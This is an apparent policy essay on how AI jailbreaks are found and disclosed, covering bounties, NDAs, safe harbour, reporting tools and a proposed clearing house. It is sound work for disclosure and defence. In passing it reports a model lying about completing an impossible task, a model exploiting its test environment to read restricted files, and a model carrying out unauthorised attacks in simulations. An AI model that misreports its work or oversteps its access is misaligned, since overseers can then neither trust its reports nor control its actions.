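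The chance could easily be that low. Many people attack a popular model after its release, so a missed jailbreak may soon become public. But honest testers miss jailbreaks too, and clients would struggle to tell an unlucky tester from a lenient one. The reply also assumes the developer wants to know about the flaws. That is reasonable for a private report, since the developer would rather fix a jailbreak than see criminals use it. It is less reasonable for the published summary, where a developer may prefer good news.

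Developers do publish some bad news. Anthropic printed the institute's account of its jailbreak, with the caveats. It also included a statement by METR, which had tested whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. These examples are evidence against wholesale censorship, but they can't show what the companies left out.

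Who rates the flaws also matters. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic itself rated the incident low severity. The rating may be correct, but a company is not a neutral judge of its own model's misbehavior. Similarly, Anthropic's draft severity scale doesn't let assessors lower a jailbreak's calculated level, but they could still choose low scores on the axes that produce it.

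Bounties have a similar conflict of interest, and it is worse in one respect. The developer decides whether a report is new and serious enough to earn a reward, so it saves money each time it rejects one. A hired tester gets paid even if the developer disputes a finding, so they can argue about its severity without risking their fee.

Testers who rank developers in public face a different pressure. A developer that dislikes its position on FAR.AI's leaderboard could stop giving FAR.AI early access to its models. But a good result is worth more to a developer when the tester also publishes bad ones. Gray Swan, whose contests several developers sponsor, is in a similar position.

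The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release. It has still published unwelcome results. In September 2026, a post on its blog reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Developers could make paid testing easier to trust without giving up control of the contract. They could name the testers and publish the hours spent, the version tested and the limits on access. Anthropic did this for some of its testers, but not for the partner with the most favourable result. Developers could also let each tester publish its own short statement, so that readers would know whether the tester agreed with the developer's summary, even if the details of the jailbreak stayed secret.

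## How do confidentiality and legal terms change what gets reported?

Confidentiality terms limit who learns about a jailbreak, but nobody seems to have measured whether they reduce the number that researchers report. People who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty can't freely tell the public, other companies or governments what they find. Anthropic's restriction continues even after the company has fixed the flaw. Researchers who stay outside the bounties can share their findings more freely, but they get no payment, little legal protection and sometimes no reply.

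### A researcher's options in 2026

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed advice on biological weapons from four companies' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Nobody else seems to know about it.

| Option | Payment | Who learns of the jailbreak | Freedom to publish later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a biology bounty | Up to $35,000 (Anthropic) or $50,000 (OpenAI) | The company that runs the bounty | Only with its consent |
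| Use a public form or email address | None | The company, if somebody reads the report | Often unclear |
| Publish at once | None, though the finder may gain attention | Everyone, attackers included | Not applicable |
| Stay silent | None | Nobody, until someone else finds it | Full |

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

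Anthropic shows its test questions only to participants, who must sign the NDA to join, so the researcher has to promise secrecy before finding out whether the jailbreak is likely to earn anything. Warning the other three companies before signing might help, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules specify whether the NDA would cover a jailbreak the researcher already knew about.

### What the bounty terms forbid

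Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". For OpenAI's April 2026 round, an NDA covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The continuing programme OpenAI announced in July also requires one. The published rules give no end date for confidentiality, though the full agreements may contain exceptions not included in these summaries.

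The terms affect three groups of people who might want to know about the jailbreak:

- **The public.** After Anthropic patches a jailbreak, the finder still needs permission to describe it, so customers can't learn from the finder how the safeguards failed or how long the fix took.
- **Other companies.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second company. Anthropic's wording leaves little doubt, because it covers disclosure to anyone outside the programme. The company can still pass the report on itself. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use it.
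- **Governments.** A participant would apparently need consent to brief officials, and the law seldom requires the company to do so.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report under laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. These laws therefore probably don't require a company to report a jailbreak that a tester found and the company quietly fixed.

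The confidentiality terms also restrict participants more than they restrict Anthropic. Anthropic may use, share or publish the data participants submit, with no time limit. But a participant who disagrees with the company's account of a test can't publish the evidence without Anthropic's consent.

### Anthropic's unpaid cyber channel

After Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe terms that differ from those of the biology bounty in almost every way.

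| | Biology bounty | Cyber channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, but Anthropic also has a safety reason to be stricter about biology. Defenders can still patch a software flaw that someone finds with a published cyber jailbreak, but nobody can recall instructions for a pathogen. This justifies keeping the method and the answers secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed and that the company has fixed it.

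Agreeing on when to publish can also take a long time if neither side has a deadline. In the policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. If the cyber channel works the same way, a slow reply could delay publication indefinitely.

### Reporting without joining a bounty

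Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats, and the page mentions neither payment nor an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers who won't agree to permanent confidentiality have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons directly to developers, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. The company also accepts jailbreak reports by email, although its disclosure policy and security bounty give different addresses. Longpre and colleagues observe that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers.

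A report sent to the address a company provides may still go unanswered. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI at the address its bounty rules give for problems with its models and got only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

He and Gleave also tried the reporting tools that Google recommends for jailbreaks. A user can click a thumbs-down button and label the answer unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. There is also a separate form for illegal content, with a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to describe the technique that produced it. An engineer who received the complaint might therefore block that answer without learning how to prevent others produced the same way.

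Help Net Security reports that OpenAI invites researchers to apply for its private jailbreak campaigns "when they arrive". Someone who finds a jailbreak in a field with no open campaign may have to wait for one, or report it to the company without agreed terms.

### The case against NDAs

Both critics have a professional interest in this dispute. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for governments as well as developers. Both would get more public credit if testers could publish. But Gleave also depends on developers' cooperation, so criticising them is a risk for him.

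They argue that AI companies have copied a recent and unpopular practice from software security. Under the older custom, a researcher kept a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor fixed it, then published. The researcher could privately warn other affected firms in the meantime. An NDA with no end date removes the deadline. The software evidence suggests that deadlines matter, since vendors patched much faster once a flaw was public. OpenAI and Anthropic may need less pressure than most software vendors did, because a company that pays $50,000 for a jailbreak presumably wants to fix it.

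A more serious drawback is that an NDA can stop the finder from warning other affected companies. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, such an NDA protects the public only if the company that bought the report warns the other three.

The NDA may also bind people whose reports OpenAI rejects, because its wording covers all findings, not just those that earn a reward. If the company decides a jailbreak isn't serious, it has less reason to insist on secrecy, but a participant who disagrees still can't ask outsiders to judge. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this complaint about the GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Such comments show that some people dislike the terms, but not whether any of them could have found a jailbreak.

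### The case for NDAs

A published jailbreak can do harm before the developer patches it. In biology, a single use might be enough to do that harm, so even a fast patch could come too late. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak of this kind on social media.

Besides the jailbreak itself, an NDA protects the developer's test questions and the details of its classifiers. If a participant leaked Anthropic's test questions, other people could tailor their attacks to them, and the company would have to write new ones. Leaked details of the classifiers would also help attackers. A developer that couldn't rely on secrecy would probably give outsiders less access, so testers would find fewer flaws. This argument is strongest for unreleased systems and weaker for a jailbreak that someone found on the public version of a model without the company's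 help.

Even after a patch, a full description of a jailbreak may help attackers target other models or find a variant that works.

### Would a time limit satisfy both sides?

A time limit on confidentiality wouldn't be enough by itself, because a biological jailbreak doesn't stop being dangerous on a fixed date. A rule that also distinguishes between kinds of information would work better.

| Terms | Developer can patch first | Other companies can patch | Public learns of the failure | Attackers get the method |
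|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | No | Yes, but attackers know too | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent NDA | Yes | Only if the developer tells them | Only if the developer says so | Only through a leak |
| Everything published after 60 days | Usually | Late | Yes | Yes, after 60 days |
| Summary published after 60 days, other companies told privately at once | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only what the summary gives away |

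Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms like those in the last row. Under their NDA, the finder would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The finder could also tell governments and other affected companies.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It may warn other developers whose systems could be affected, and it may withhold details that would help someone make biological or similar weapons.

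Sixty days should usually be enough for a shallow fix, since Anthropic took about two weeks to block the technique Amazon reported in June. But the policy is too new to have results, and Transluce says it may sign NDAs that prevent it from following the policy.

The hardest part is deciding how much a summary can safely contain. Naming the general type of attack could save a skilled attacker weeks of searching. But Trajectory Labs failed to turn a published technique into a universal jailbreak. That was a single attempt, but it suggests that a description is much less useful than a working prompt, at least against well-defended models.

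### Legal risk and safe harbour

Researchers who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts and may fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, asked developers to promise good-faith testers protection from both. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published a year later by 34 researchers, many of whom worked on the first paper, offers legal wording that developers can adopt.

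In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", research and report flaws in good faith. The promise applies to research that follows the policy, and the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email, but the policy doesn't make clear that the people who send them have the same protection. Anthropic also doesn't promise to leave their accounts open. Bounty participants are in a better position, because Anthropic gives them a copy of its model and permission to attack it.

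HackerOne published a standard promise for AI testing in January 2026. As Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports, a company that adopts it agrees to do the following:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it
- exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service
- support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorised work

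However, the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would need the same promise from all four. Transluce puts some pressure on developers to offer safe harbour, since it may not give advance warning to those that don't.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that ten American state bills on advanced AI regulate developers, not researchers. The bills therefore don't directly threaten people who look for jailbreaks, but none includes a safe harbour to protect security research that uses AI.

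### Developers grade their own flaws

A developer decides whether a report about its own product is serious, and in a confidential programme outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic grades biological jailbreaks with an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI pays for partial successes at its discretion. Both companies have financial and reputational reasons to rate reports as less serious.

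Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A tester could appeal to an independent expert, and the developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert. Each overruling would appear in published totals, so a company that regularly marked reports down would damage its reputation.

Many high-scoring reports in Anthropic's first bounty got their scores by exploiting the grading, and publishing a detailed rubric would make that easier. An appeal to an expert avoids this problem because the expert can see the rubric without making it public. Appeals would add costs only for disputed reports.

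### How many reports do these terms prevent?

Critics say the present system keeps many flaws hidden. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, their summary of the 34-author paper, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that many researchers don't report flaws at all or tell only one developer, but the summary gives no count. The table separates what researchers have counted from what they infer.

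| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| 36% of 264 AI vendors had no reporting channel that researchers could find | Count of published policies |
| Of 12 reporting systems, 3 accept anonymous reports and 8 coordinate with other organisations | Comparison of forms and policies |
| Many AI researchers don't know where to report | Discussions with researchers, no percentage |
| Many researchers withhold flaws or tell one developer | Experts' statement, no percentage |
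| NDAs keep capable testers away | Individual testimony and forum comments |
| A safe harbour or clearing house would bring in more reports | Argument, partly from experience with software |

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing percentages matter. Suppose 100 researchers each find a serious jailbreak. Without an NDA, all of them report it to the developer, but four also publish before the patch, and each early publication does $5 million of harm. An NDA would prevent that $20 million of harm, but some of the other researchers would refuse to sign.

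If each unreported jailbreak does $1 million of harm and people who refuse to sign an NDA stay silent, the NDA is worthwhile as long as fewer than 20 refuse. But those who refuse can also post their jailbreaks on X, which is the early publication the NDA is meant to prevent. If they do, the NDA is worthwhile only if fewer than four refuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic know how many accepted applicants never signed the terms, and could easily publish that number as partial evidence of how the terms affect reporting. They don't know how many people saw the terms and didn't apply. A survey of researchers could cover that, as well as what they did with their findings. Comparing how many reports Anthropic's two programmes receive would be less informative, because the programmes also differ in subject, payment and entry rules.

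### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the free tool that Longpre and colleagues built, tries to make it easier to warn everyone affected. It works in four main steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal report and directs the person to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
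2. The tool shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30.
3. It suggests recipients based on the models and the kind of flaw. For a jailbreak that works on four models, these would include the four developers and perhaps CERT.
4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to the recipients they choose. The tool doesn't keep a central copy.

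The design is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports, who wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Existing forms range from 7 fields to 53.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the flaw-reporting tool to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team fixed both. These changes made the tool easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

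The tool also doesn't release anyone from an NDA, so a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty would still need Anthropic's consent before using it to warn other companies.

### Who would run and pay for a clearing house?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would verify submitters' identities, accept jailbreaks year-round and grade them on a common scale, with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to respond. After that, the finder could publish with credit and collect a reward. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

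Participating developers would fund the rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give a budget or explain who would pay for staff, secure computers and specialists.

Even splitting the cost of the rewards fairly would be difficult. Suppose four developers join, and the clearing house pays $35,000 for each of 40 jailbreaks a year, or $1.4 million in total. One developer's models account for 30 of them. If the four pay equal shares, each pays $350,000, and the three with better safeguards subsidise the fourth. If each pays for its own flaws, the fourth pays $1.05 million and also looks worst in the published figures. That developer would have good reason not to join, although its users and the public would benefit most if it did. Governments could solve this by making membership compulsory or paying the costs themselves.

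Funding from developers could also weaken the organisation's independence, as it can for hired testers. A fixed contribution, agreed several years in advance, would make it harder for a developer to punish the organisation for an unwelcome grade.

Security would be expensive too. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks and tracks repairs would have to store them. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. Secrecy about the Linux flaw Dirty Frag, for example, broke down within hours. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the clearing house could limit the damage by sending the full prompt only to developers whose models it had confirmed to be vulnerable.
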